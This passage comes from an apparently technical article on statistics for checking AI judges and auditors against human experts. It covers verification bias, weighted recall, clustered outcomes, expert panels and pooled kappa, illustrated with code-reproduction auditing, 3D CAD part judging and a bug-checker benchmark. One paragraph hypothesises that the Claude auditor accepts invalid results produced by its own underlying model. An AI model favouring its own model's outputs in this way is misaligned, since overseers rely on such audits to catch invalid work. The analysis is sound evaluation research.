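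The two versions of the code confirm this. The reviewers found 33 invalid outcomes out of 409 with the original code and six out of 409 with the refined version. Codex's kappa is 0.83 for both because its false flags also fell, from three to one. The second kappa is uncertain because it depends on only six invalid outcomes. If Codex had missed two of them instead of one, kappa would have been 0.72. The Wilson interval for its recall on those six is 44% to 97%.

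Some of the 775 correct passes may have been easy, because the auditors inspected only results that matched numerically, while the reviewers covered every task in the eight papers. Across the benchmark, about 11% of outcomes did not match. Removing 11% of the 818, or about 90, from the correct passes would still leave Codex's kappa at 0.83.

Codex's errors also barely change the paper's main finding, that the refined versions raise the average success rate from 76.4% to 92.6%. With the original code, Codex missed seven invalid outcomes and wrongly flagged three valid ones, so it overstated the success rate by about one percentage point. With the refined versions, it made one error of each kind, which cancel out. Correcting the verdicts would therefore make the improvement slightly larger.

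Whether Codex is really better than Claude is less certain. Both auditors judged the same outcomes, so the comparison depends on the invalid ones that only one of them caught. If Claude caught none of the eight that Codex missed, then Codex alone caught seven and Claude alone caught none. Two equally good auditors would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.6% of the time. If Claude caught all eight, the split is 15 to 8, and the probability is 21%. Wang and colleagues do not report how many invalid outcomes both auditors caught.

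### What a balanced sample would have missed

If the reviewers had copied the design of the circuit study, they would have read all 35 outcomes that Codex flagged and 35 chosen at random from the 783 it passed. Eight of those 783 were invalid, so the random 35 would include 35 × 8 / 783, or about 0.4, invalid outcomes on average. There is a 69% chance that they would include none, in which case recall over the 70 outcomes read would be 31 out of 31, or 100%. There is a 26% chance that they would include one, in which case recall would be 31 out of 32, or 97%. Recall over all 818 outcomes is 31 out of 39, or 79%.

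By contrast, the sample would underestimate specificity. If it contained no missed cases, it would have 35 correct passes and four false flags, giving a specificity of 90% instead of 99.5%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, because a test's result affects whether anyone verifies the patient's true condition. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The test detects 80% of the cases and clears 90% of the healthy people. If doctors verify everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, recall appears to be 98% and specificity 47%. Precision and negative predictive value are still correct, as in any sample chosen by verdict.

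The standard correction is the Begg and Greenes method mentioned earlier, which dates from 1983 and weights each group by its true size:

recall = F × p / (F × p + U × m)

F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, and p and m are the shares of checked items in each group that are invalid. If one of the 35 unflagged outcomes in the sample were invalid, it would represent 783 / 35, or about 22.4, invalid outcomes that Codex had passed. The corrected recall would then be 31 / (31 + 22.4), or 58%.

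The correction can be large. In a heart study that Alonzo describes, doctors confirmed the diagnosis in 62.5% of patients with a positive ultrasound stress test but only 6.9% of those with a negative one. The correction lowered recall from 74% among the confirmed patients to 24%.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found a similar drop with AI verifiers. Their scanners read the logs of AI agents to find flaws in the benchmark, such as a task that doesn't specify the format of the answer. They aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged logs per benchmark. GPT-5.4's scanner for unclear answer formats caught 14 of the 20 flawed logs in the sample, or 70%. After weighting, its recall was only 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%, because the six missed logs represented at least 40 in the full set. Even the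 corrected figure may be too high, since the graders could see the scanners' output.

The correction assumes that, among results with the same verdict, whether a result is checked does not depend on whether it is invalid. Drawing randomly from each verdict group satisfies this assumption. If reviewers pick unflagged results that look suspicious, they will find more missed invalid results than a random draw would, and the corrected recall will be too low.

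### Why the corrected recall stays imprecise

Weighting removes the bias, but a few missed cases then determine the result. With 35 unflagged outcomes checked, Codex's corrected recall is 100% if none is invalid, 58% if one is and 41% if two are. It cannot come out near the true 79%. The table shows how this changes if the reviewers check more of the 783, assuming that they also check all 35 flagged outcomes:

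| Unflagged outcomes checked | Average number of missed cases found | Chance of finding none | Middle 95% of corrected recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.4 | 69% | 41% to 100% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 33% | 57% to 100% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 9% | 61% to 100% |
| 400 | 4.1 | 0.3% | 69% to 94% |
| 783 | 8 | 0% | 79% |

Finding no missed cases in a sample of 35 is therefore weak evidence that there are none. If Codex had missed 62 invalid outcomes, its recall would be only 33%, but a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

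*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a published study with this problem. The study tested self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer and reported a corrected recall of 100%. The swabs missed no cases among the women whose diagnosis doctors had checked, but a single missed case would have lowered the corrected recall to 70%.

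Lawyers face the same difficulty when they search millions of documents for the few that a court case requires. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) points out that people evaluating their own search have an incentive to check fewer unretrieved documents, because recall looks perfect if they find no relevant ones there. In his simulations, putting about 80% of the checks on unretrieved documents gave close to the narrowest intervals for recall, though it left fewer checks for estimating precision. An equal split is therefore a poor design when the main question is how much a verifier misses.

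Other evidence can reduce the amount of checking needed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes sorting items into groups with a classifier and checking a random sample from each, sampling more where the share of violations is neither very low nor very high. The estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people make the final decisions. The findings Codex left uncertain and the outcomes only Claude flagged would be natural groups to check in full. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg and Greenes correction to several tests on the same people, which would suit a comparison of two auditors.

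The number of invalid outcomes also limits how precisely recall can be estimated, even when reviewers read every outcome. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring a recall of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points takes about 100 confirmed positives. At the 4.8% rate of invalid outcomes in the ReproBridge sample, reviewers would have to read about 2,100 outcomes to find that many. With 39 positives, the Wilson interval for Codex's recall is 64% to 89%.

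### Many outcomes from few papers

That interval assumes 39 independent invalid outcomes, but one decision by an agent can make several results invalid. The three projected timings described above came from the same shortcut in the same paper. That paper has 58 tasks from nine experiments, and another of the eight papers has nine tasks from a single experiment. An auditor that catches a shortcut in one result will probably catch it in the others.

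Statisticians call such groups clusters. If n items come in clusters of about k, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent items. If the 39 invalid outcomes were spread evenly over eight papers, with about five in each and a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about 18. The interval for Codex's recall would then be 57% to 92%. The true loss could be larger or smaller, since Wang and colleagues publish the counts by version of the code but not by paper. They do warn that outcomes within a paper are not independent draws.

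A cluster bootstrap resamples whole papers instead of single outcomes, so it doesn't require guessing the correlation. With only eight papers it is still unreliable, because one paper with many invalid outcomes could dominate the result. Reviewing the same number of outcomes across all 36 papers, with fewer tasks from each, would have given more information about recall.

### Who reviewed the outcomes, and whose outcomes they were

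The two reviewers had to record separate judgements before comparing them and agreeing on a final label. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers initially agreed, or say that they were blinded to the auditors' verdicts. Under the protocol, reviewers could use an auditor's explanation to "identify claims to inspect", but not as evidence. They could therefore apparently read the explanations, which may have raised the auditors' measured precision and recall. The reviewers did find eight invalid outcomes that Codex had passed, so they were not merely confirming its verdicts.

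The published counts also suggest which model produced the reviewed outcomes. Claude, as an auditor, flagged four of the refined outcomes in the sample. In the first evaluation, which Wang and colleagues used to compare the auditors, it rejected six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's refined results but at most three from any other model. If all the reviewed outcomes came from one model in that evaluation, that model must have been Sonnet 4.6.

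Claude's recall of 62% may therefore not apply to results from other models, especially Opus 5, the model Claude runs on. In the same evaluation, Opus 5 produced 961 matching results from the original code. Codex rejected 43 of them and Claude rejected none. If Codex's flags were as precise there as in the reviewed sample, nearly 40 of those results were invalid and Claude missed all of them. Claude may accept more invalid results when they come from its own model, or Codex's flags may have been less precise on these runs. Human labels for Opus 5's results would help determine which explanation is correct.

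### Word-matching detectors and blinded annotators

A verifier can also have high precision and low recall when positives are fairly common. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) asked four small language models to write C++ functions from software requirements and explain their reasoning in short steps. They ran each model once with a general prompt and once with instructions to write secure code. A detector searched the steps for phrases about security, such as validating input or preventing harm.

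Two graduate students independently labelled 150 steps, half from each prompt, without seeing the model, the prompt or the detector's verdict. The detector flagged 19 steps. The first annotator also marked 15 of them and the second 17, so the detector's precision was 0.79 against the first and 0.89 against the second. Its recall was only 0.39 and 0.35, because the first annotator marked 38 steps overall and the second marked more. The detector's kappa with each annotator works out at about 0.4, while the annotators' kappa with each other was at least 0.73.

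The low recall was visible because the sample did not depend on the detector's verdicts, so most of the labelled steps were unflagged. A sample of 19 flagged and 19 unflagged steps would have included only about three of the 23 steps that the detector missed according to the first annotator's labels, and measured recall would have been about 82%.

Missing more than half of the positives also shrank the measured effect of the secure prompt. If the detector's error rates are the same for both prompts, the measured change in the share of security steps equals the true change multiplied by Youden's index. The first annotator saw that share rise by 26.7 percentage points under the secure prompt. The index against that annotator's labels is 0.36, which predicts a measured rise of 9.6 points. The second annotator saw a rise of 24.0 points, which predicts a measured rise of about 8. The detector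 measured a rise of 9.3 points on these steps, so it got the direction of the change right but understated its size.

The detector's measured precision is probably too high, as Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge, because they removed generic words such as "ensure" and "robust" after seeing annotators reject many of the matches, and then scored the revised detector on the same 150 steps. The steps are also clustered by requirement, since several come from the same text. For their main results, the researchers handled this clustering with a bootstrap that resamples whole sections of requirements. There are 166 of these sections, which makes the bootstrap much more reliable than one that resamples eight papers.

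A second detector in the study looks for stubs, functions with little or no working code. Unlike the sample of steps, its sample over-represents flagged cases. The annotators labelled 20 functions from each of five classes, three of which count as stubs, so the detector had flagged 60% of the sample but only about 28% of all functions. Recall in the sample was 0.91 and 0.86. Weighting the flagged and unflagged functions by their true shares lowers it to about 0.72 and 0.61. Precision in the sample, 0.65 and 0.82, also needs weighting, because empty functions make up about two thirds of all the stubs the detector flags but only a third of those in the sample.

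## Generated 3D parts judged by panels of two and five people

When one person labels every item, as in the circuit study, each disagreement counts against the verifier, even where the expert was wrong. When two or more experts label items independently, researchers can measure how often they disagree and estimate the highest kappa a verifier could reach. Two studies of computer-aided design (CAD) did this for 3D parts that language models had generated from written descriptions. Five people had a kappa of 0.53 with each other in one study, and two people had a kappa of 0.757 in the other. In the second study, three AI judges seemed to agree with the two people more than the two agreed with each other, partly because the researchers left out the cases on which the two people differed.

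### Geometry tests compared with a majority of five

Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, check parts with short programs that measure the finished solid. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes about 15 of these tests for each part from its description. For a disk with four holes, one test checks that there are five curved faces, one for the outer wall and one for each hole. It counted eight on one generated disk, because the holes had broken through the edge and become open slots. A part passes overall only if it passes every test. The tests accept any value for a dimension that the description doesn't specify, whereas comparing the part with a reference shape would penalise a value that differed from the reference.

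The researchers improved the tests over four rounds by running them on correct parts and on mutants, which are versions of a correct part that a model has deliberately spoiled. On new mutants, the share detected rose from 55% to 73% for loosely worded descriptions and from 64% to 79% for detailed ones. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because some undetected mutants may not have been faulty. An automatic filter confirmed that each mutant had a different shape from the original, but a part can change shape and still fit a loose description. In addition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the tests and the new mutants, and it may overlook the same kinds of fault in both roles. Having people label real output avoids both problems.

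The five annotators were postgraduate researchers with experience in computer vision and CAD. They opened each of 125 randomly drawn parts in FreeCAD, a design program, and decided whether it met every requirement in its description. They did not see the test results, the method that produced the part or any reference solution. The majority accepted 98 parts (78.4%) and rejected 27.

The five annotators' Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. An earlier version of the study used two annotators, whose kappa was 0.54. Adding three people barely changed the figure because kappa is based on the average agreement between pairs of annotators, which a larger panel does not raise. The larger panel may still produce better labels by voting.

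In the rival pass-or-fail metric, a vision-language model judges pictures of the part. With "pass" as the positive class, its precision was above 0.9, but its recall was only 0.357 (35 of the 98 parts that the majority had accepted). Its observed agreement with the majority was 47.2%, and its kappa works out at about 0.14. Passing every part would have given 78.4% agreement. The geometry tests matched the majority more closely.

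Mallis and colleagues also used the area under the ROC curve to compare metrics that give a score instead of a verdict. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted part scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Metric | What it scores | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| CADTests | Share of the stated requirements that the part meets | 0.848 |
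| Vision-language model | How well pictures of the part fit the description | 0.680 |
| Chamfer distance | Average gap between the part's surface and a reference part's | 0.674 |
| CLIP score | Similarity of image and text in a model trained to match them | 0.59 |

With 98 accepted and 27 rejected parts, a standard approximation gives intervals of about 0.78 to 0.92 for CADTests and 0.57 to 0.79 for the vision-language model. The two results differ by about 2.6 standard errors, even without accounting for both methods having scored the same parts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

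Scores can rank parts well and still give poor verdicts, because the area under the curve doesn't depend on the pass mark. The benchmark uses the strictest possible pass mark, requiring a part to pass every test. Averaged over 15 methods and both kinds of description, about 57% of the parts that the methods produced passed, compared with the 78% that the panel accepted in its sample. The two groups of parts may differ, but the gap suggests that the tests reject many parts that people find acceptable. A small error rate per test would be enough to cause this. If each of 15 tests independently failed a sound part 1% of the time, 14% of sound parts would fail at least one.

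### Two raters and three vision-language models

In *Text-to-CadQuery*, Xie and Ju (2025) trained models to write CadQuery, a Python-based language for describing parts. One of their measures is the share of generated parts that Google's Gemini 3 Flash judges to match a reference part, based on side-by-side pictures of the two.

Two PhD students with CAD experience checked Gemini's verdicts on 180 pairs of pictures, 60 from each of three models, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts. Each student independently decided whether the two pictures in a pair showed the same design. They saw the pictures in random order, without Gemini's verdict or the name of the model. The students agreed on 159 pairs, or 88.3%, with a kappa of 0.757. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, also judged the same pairs.

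Xie and Ju then compared the three AI judges with the students on the 159 pairs where the students had agreed. Kappa was 0.783 for Gemini, 0.834 for GPT-5.5 and 0.907 for GPT-4.1. All three are higher than the kappa between the students, and the researchers conclude that AI judges agree with people as well as two people agree with each other.

### The effect of dropping the disputed pairs

The students' score of 0.757 covers all 180 pairs, while the judges' scores exclude the 21 that the students disagreed on. A third person as good as the students would therefore also score higher on the remaining 159 pairs than on the full set.

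It is possible to put the disputed pairs back without knowing how anyone judged them. There are only two answers, so on a disputed pair each judge agrees with exactly one of the two students. Over 21 such pairs, a judge agrees with the average student 10.5 times. Gemini matched the students on 142 of the 159 undisputed pairs, so its average agreement with one student over the full set is

(142 + 10.5) / 180 = 84.7%

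| | Agreement on the 159 undisputed pairs | Average agreement with one student on all 180 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| The other student | 100% | 88.3% |

Because Gemini's output was "yes" for exactly half the pairs, its average kappa with the students is 2 × 0.847 − 1, or 0.69, which is lower than the students' 0.757, although the published 0.783 is higher. Only GPT-4.1 matched at least 148.5 of the 159 undisputed pairs (93.4%), the number a judge needed to agree with each student as often as the students agreed with each other.

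These corrected figures still support the claim of human-level agreement fairly well. The Wilson interval for the students' own agreement is 83% to 92%, which includes the figures for all three judges. But the evidence is weakest for Gemini, the judge that produces the study's scores. Gemini's inconsistency may explain part of its shortfall. On 60 of the pairs, three identical requests gave the same answer 91.7% of the time, and rendering the parts from another viewpoint changed 8.3% or 13.3% of the answers. The students did not rate any pairs twice, so their consistency is unknown.

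Dropping disputed items raises a verifier's scores for two reasons. The reference labels become more accurate, because two independent experts are less likely to both be wrong than one expert is. The sample also becomes easier, because experts disagree mostly about borderline cases, and a verifier will probably do worse on those too. The first effect improves the measurement, but the second makes the verifier look better than it will be in use, where nobody removes the borderline cases.

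*AltRA-Test* (2026) formally tests an AI judge by comparing agreement in panels that include it with agreement among people alone. On 300 items with known answers, human annotators were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So agreement with people can be good evidence of accuracy. The test doesn't work when people barely agree, because a judge with no information can then pass, and *AltRA-Test* recommends it only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Both CAD panels are well above that. The exact rule for passing also matters. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of software that detects seizures in newborns, tried several rules on artificial data that mixed experts and non-experts. A rule based on average kappa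 separated the two groups best, while the "any rater" rule did hardly better than passing everybody.

### How expert errors limit kappa

Suppose that half of all parts are sound and that each expert mislabels 10% of parts, independently of the others. A perfect verifier agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, which is 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.5, so

kappa = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

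Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

kappa = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

For a verifier with error rate v and an expert with error rate e, the same steps give

kappa = (1 − 2v)(1 − 2e)

A perfect verifier therefore has a kappa of 1 − 2e with one expert, which is the square root of the experts' kappa with each other. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives a similar relation for essay grades and finds that agreement between two human graders underestimates the best score a program could achieve, and by more when the graders make more errors. When the kappa between experts is 0.64, a verifier's maximum kappa is 0.80 against one of those experts and higher against a panel.

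A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of the experts are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Consider a verifier with an error rate of 5%. Its kappa depends heavily on which reference the researchers choose:

| Reference | Errors in the reference | Kappa of a perfect verifier | Kappa of a verifier with 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 10% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
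| Two experts, disputed items dropped | 1.2% | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The verifier agrees with an expert more closely (0.72) than two experts agree with each other (0.64), which in this model means it is more accurate than a single expert. But it is not superhuman, because it makes nearly twice as many errors as a majority of three ordinary experts. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) define rater equivalence as the smallest number of people whose combined label scores better than the program. This verifier's rater equivalence is three, because a second expert cannot settle a disagreement with the first.

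The same model gives a rough error rate for each panel. If sound and faulty parts were equally common, a kappa of 0.53 between experts would make 1 − 2e the square root of 0.53, or 0.73, so each expert's error rate e would be about 14%. A majority of five would then be wrong about 2% of the time. But about 79% of the 125 CAD parts were sound, which raises chance agreement. If errors are equally likely on sound and faulty parts, a kappa of 0.53 then implies an error rate of about 10% for each expert and about 1% for the majority.

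In the other study, the two students' kappa of 0.757 with each other implies that each was wrong on about 6.5% of pairs. Given that rate, Gemini's average kappa of 0.69 with them implies that it was wrong on about 10%.

### Mistakes that experts share

All of these estimates assume that experts err independently. They may not, because experts with similar training look for the same faults, and they may all misread a vague description or disagree about what it means. One description in the CAD benchmark is of a cylinder with a piece cut out of the top, "approximately 1/4th the length and diameter" of the original, but it does not specify the shape of the cut or how far from a quarter is acceptable. Standards can also vary between occasions, as when software maintainers reject patches that had already been merged.

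The panel's kappa of 0.53 fits at least two very different situations. In one, every part has a clear answer and each annotator occasionally slips. In the other, annotators never slip on clear parts, but about 32% of the parts are so ambiguous that each annotator's label is effectively a coin toss. The two situations predict different votes:

| Votes on 125 parts | Independent slips | Ambiguous parts |
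|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 73 | 88 |
| Four against one | 42 | 12 |
| Three against two | 11 | 25 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The majority label is almost always right if raters disagree because of independent slips, but it is arbitrary for about 40 of the 125 parts if they disagree because those parts are ambiguous. About half of those 40 labels would be rejections, so roughly 20 of the 27 "rejected" parts would have been rejected by chance. Even a metric that ranked every clear part correctly would then have an area under the curve of only about 0.92, and the geometry tests' 0.848 would be close to the best possible. Mallis and colleagues attribute the moderate agreement to the ambiguity of the task, which is closer to the second explanation, but they do not publish the vote counts needed to distinguish ambiguity from slips. The real panel's disagreements probably came from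 both.

Kappa is an even less reliable check on labels when experts make the same mistakes, because it counts those mistakes as agreement. Suppose each expert still errs on 10% of balanced items, but all of them get the same 5% wrong and make their other mistakes independently. A majority of three is now wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% when all mistakes are independent. A majority of five is wrong 5.1% of the time, and adding experts can't bring that below 5%. The experts' kappa with each other nevertheless rises from 0.64 to 0.81, so a panel with higher agreement may produce worse labels.

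Majority voting can add errors. If 60% of experts would misread a particular description, the majority of a three-person panel will misread it 65% of the time, and the majority of a five-person panel 68% of the time.

Shared mistakes also make it harder to interpret the verifier's score. Resnick and colleagues imagine a balanced set of items on which 10% of the human labels are wrong. A perfect classifier agrees with the labels 90% of the time. A classifier that is right on only 80% of items also agrees 90% of the time if it repeats all the human errors and makes an equal number of its own. Both have a kappa of 0.80. They conclude that no correction can recover a classifier's true accuracy without assuming how its errors relate to the human errors, and that assuming the two are unrelated is usually unsafe.

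That assumption is especially doubtful for Xie and Ju's study, because the students and the AI judges all looked at pictures. A part that is 10% too thick may look right to both in a rendering. The researchers compared the students' agreed labels with two geometric checks. The first rescales both parts to the same size and requires their surfaces to match closely. The second keeps their original sizes and compares their dimensions, volume, position and how their surfaces connect. Kappa with the students was 0.549 for the first check and 0.543 for the second, far lower than for any of the AI judges.

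Gemini and the surface check disagreed on 27 of the 159 undisputed pairs, and the students agreed with Gemini on 23 of them. This could mean that the surface check is too strict, or that people and the model miss the same faults. The published figures also imply that Gemini and the surface check agreed with each other but not with the students on another 13 pairs. Those 13 would be a good place to look for mistakes that both students made.

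The difference has a large effect on the scores. Gemini accepted 60.5% of the smallest CadQuery model's output, but only 43.1% passed the strict check at original size. The human study supports using Gemini to judge whether two parts look alike, but not whether a workshop could make the part to specification. Xie and Ju acknowledge this and rely mainly on the geometric checks.

*Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) has the same limitation, because its three annotators saw the same eight pictures as the AI judge. The annotators, students with engineering backgrounds, did not know which model had made each part or how the others had scored it. Their scores ranked the seven models in largely the same order as the judge's. The geometry study, by contrast, gave its annotators the design file, so they could rotate the part, look inside it and take measurements.

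### Voting, discussion and separate scores

A majority vote combines labels well when every item has a right answer and the experts' errors are mostly careless. But it hides how close the vote was. A verifier that rejects a part that three of five annotators accepted receives the same penalty as if all five had accepted it.

Requiring a unanimous vote avoids this but excludes more items as the panel grows. If each expert independently mislabels 10% of items, two experts disagree on 18% of them, three on 27% and five on 41%. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* also found that, with more raters, unanimity discarded more of the data and the average majority became weaker. A five-person version of the CadQuery study would therefore have dropped more pairs and probably reported even higher agreement for the same AI judges.

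Discussion can correct mistakes that a majority vote would keep. If one annotator notices a missing hole that four colleagues overlooked, they can point it out and the group will then label the part correctly. But the group may also follow its most senior or most confident member. Researchers need to record each expert's judgement before the discussion, because the final labels don't show how often the experts would have agreed independently.

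*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a review of research on protecting AI systems that search documents, shows one way to do this. Two annotators coded each paper, and a third person settled any disagreement. The published data keep both original answers wherever the annotators recorded a disagreement. The review warns that a kappa of 1.00 for the 15 text fields with no recorded disagreement reflects text entered by consensus, not independent agreement.

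The third option is to compare the verifier with each expert separately and average the results. Resnick and colleagues recommend this in most cases. They prefer it to scoring against the experts' vote when an item has no objectively right answer, or when an error on an obvious case does more harm than an error on a borderline one. Averaging lowers a verifier's score slightly for siding with two experts against three, and much more for contradicting all five.

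For a part with stated dimensions, there is usually a right answer, and a part that does not fit is useless whether the fault is obvious or subtle. In such cases, Resnick and colleagues find no method of combining human labels that is guaranteed to work. They prove that a panel of three can rank two classifiers in the wrong order even when a single rater ranks them correctly. They advise obtaining the true answer for at least some items. This is fairly easy for CAD parts because software can measure a solid exactly, although someone still has to decide what a vague description requires.

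*ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants offer useful help that the user did not ask for, compares its AI judge with both majority grades and individual human ratings. On the 45 items with at least three human ratings, the judge gave the same grade as the majority 64.4% of the time and was within one grade 93.3% of the time. The second comparison uses all 258 individual ratings, including those on items with too few ratings for a majority. Reporting both requires no extra labels, and a large difference between them would show that the result depends on how the researchers handled disagreement.

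### What each additional expert can reveal

Labels from a single expert, as in the circuit study, show how often the expert and the verifier disagree, but not how often the expert is wrong.

With a second expert, researchers can measure how consistent people are and, if the errors are independent, estimate an average error rate. They can also see which items are disputed, but not which expert is right or whether one is generally better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats agreement between raters as a prerequisite for using their labels as a reference, and recommends that experts write down the decision rules and examples first. If two experts disagree often on a trial batch, a clearer rule may help more than a third opinion.

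A third expert makes a majority vote possible and allows a separate error rate for each person. Suppose the classes are balanced, the errors are independent, and the three pairs of experts have kappas of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, where the first expert belongs to the first two pairs. By the formula above, each kappa is the product of two experts' values of 1 − 2e. The first expert's value is then

√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.90

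which is an error rate of 5%. The other two experts err on 10% and 15%. Three experts are still too few to test the assumption of independence by looking at how the votes split. Every vote is either three to none or two to one, and the average agreement between pairs already determines how many there are of each.

Five experts can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and different mixtures of these splits can produce the same average agreement, as in the table of votes above. Many 3–2 votes would suggest ambiguous items rather than occasional slips. Five experts also provide a better human benchmark than two. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) compares each rater with the average of all the others, which shows how well a typical person would do if scored like the model. Doing the same with the CAD panel would show whether the geometry tests match the consensus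 better or worse than a typical annotator does. Including an annotator's own vote in the majority would inflate their agreement with it.

With a larger panel, researchers can label fewer parts for the same effort. Five judgements on each of 125 parts come to 625. With two annotators per part, the same number of judgements would cover 312 parts, about 67 of them faulty instead of 27. If a verifier catches 80% of faulty parts, the sampling error on that figure would shrink from about 15 percentage points either way to about 10. A sensible compromise is for two people to label every part and three more to label the disputed parts and a random sample of the agreed ones. Researchers need that sample to estimate how often the first two annotators are both wrong.

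## An AI judge of bug-finding programs compared with three annotators

A kappa depends on how researchers group their items as well as on who labels them. For the CheckerBench benchmark, He and colleagues report a pooled kappa of 0.85 between an AI judge and the majority of three annotators. The judge made three kinds of decision for each of two analysis tools, and the kappas for these six combinations average 0.82. Pooling gives a higher kappa because the combinations have different base rates, even though it doesn't improve the judge's performance on any of them.

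### What the judge decides

Static analysis looks for bugs in code without running it. CheckerBench uses two static analysis tools, the Clang Static Analyzer for C and C++ and CodeQL for Java, Python, JavaScript and Go. Both run small programs that each search for one type of bug. An agent receives the fix for a known security flaw and has 50 minutes to write such a program. On average, 73.65% of attempts pass the automatic comparison of the vulnerable and repaired software, but only 32.30% pass overall. The later requirements are mainly that the attempt finishes normally and satisfies Claude Opus 5 at three stages.

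At the warning stage, the program scans a wider body of code, and the judge decides which of up to ten warnings are false alarms. The program fails if more than 25% are. At the process stage, the judge scores the agent's work out of 100, including whether the code carries out the agent's own plan, with a pass mark of 80. At the semantic stage, the judge gives a score out of ten for whether the program detects the real cause of the flaw. The pass mark is 7 for Clang and 8 for CodeQL. An agent can fail the later stages if it plans to follow the possible paths through the code but writes a program that only matches syntax patterns and ignores locks.

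### Six tables of 100 items

He and colleagues sampled 100 tasks for each tool and took one program from each task, without setting quotas for passed and failed programs. Every program received one process judgement and one semantic judgement. For each tool, 100 warnings also came from 80 programs. Three annotators with backgrounds in computer science and software development independently labelled all 600 items. They could not see the judge's labels or reasons, the final verdict, or which model and agent software had produced the program. The majority label served as the reference.

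"Positive" means a false alarm at the warning stage and an acceptable program at the other two.

| | Both positive | Only judge positive | Only majority positive | Both negative | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clang, warnings | 21 | 3 | 2 | 74 | 0.640 | 0.861 |
| CodeQL, warnings | 23 | 2 | 5 | 70 | 0.610 | 0.821 |
| Clang, process | 67 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 0.588 | 0.806 |
| CodeQL, process | 76 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 0.662 | 0.852 |
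| Clang, semantic | 59 | 7 | 4 | 30 | 0.542 | 0.760 |
| CodeQL, semantic | 65 | 5 | 3 | 27 | 0.572 | 0.813 |
| **All 600 items** | 311 | 23 | 21 | 245 | 0.506 | 0.852 |

### Why the pooled kappa is higher

Observed agreement in the pool is 556 / 600, or 92.7%, which is exactly the average of the six tables. Chance agreement averages 0.602 over the six tables but is only 0.506 in the pool, so

pooled kappa = (0.927 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.852

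About a quarter of the warnings are positive, compared with 63% to 79% of the items at the other stages. When all the stages are pooled, positives and negatives are nearly balanced, with 334 items marked positive by the judge and 332 by the annotators' majority vote. Chance agreement is therefore close to 0.5, as in the circuit study, although here the balance comes from pooling different decisions rather than from the sampling.

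The size of the drop depends on how closely the two raters' positive rates rise and fall together. If j and h are the shares of a group that the judge and the majority mark positive, then for groups of equal size

average chance agreement − pooled chance agreement = 2 × (average of j × h − average j × average h)

For the six tables, this is 2 × (0.356 − 0.308), or 0.096. The pooled calculation counts this shared variation in rates across stages as agreement beyond chance. But the judge has access to the stage it is working on, so using different rates at different stages should not raise its score.

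A judge that labelled every warning genuine and accepted every program, without reading any of them, would have a kappa of 0 in each of the six tables. On the pooled items, it would agree with the majority on 430 of 600. Chance agreement would be 0.518, so its kappa would be 0.41, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

The pooled kappa also depends on the arbitrary choice of which label counts as positive. If "positive" meant a genuine warning instead of a false alarm, most items at every stage would be positive. The verdicts and the six kappas would stay the same, but pooled chance agreement would rise to 0.598 and pooled kappa would fall to 0.817.

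Statisticians have long known about this problem in medicine. *Beyond kappa* gives the example of radiologists who are more likely to call an abnormality cancer when the patient is elderly and has a family history of the disease. If two radiologists both know the patient's age and family history, some of their agreement comes from that information and not from the image. *Measurement of interrater agreement with adjustment for covariates* (1996) also warns that ignoring such variables may inflate kappa.

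### When to pool

One remedy, described in *Beyond kappa*, is to calculate kappa for each group and average the results, weighted by group size. This gives 0.82 for CheckerBench. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes another method, which averages observed and chance agreement over the groups before calculating kappa. It also gives 0.82, and it still works when one group's kappa is undefined because that group's chance agreement is 1.

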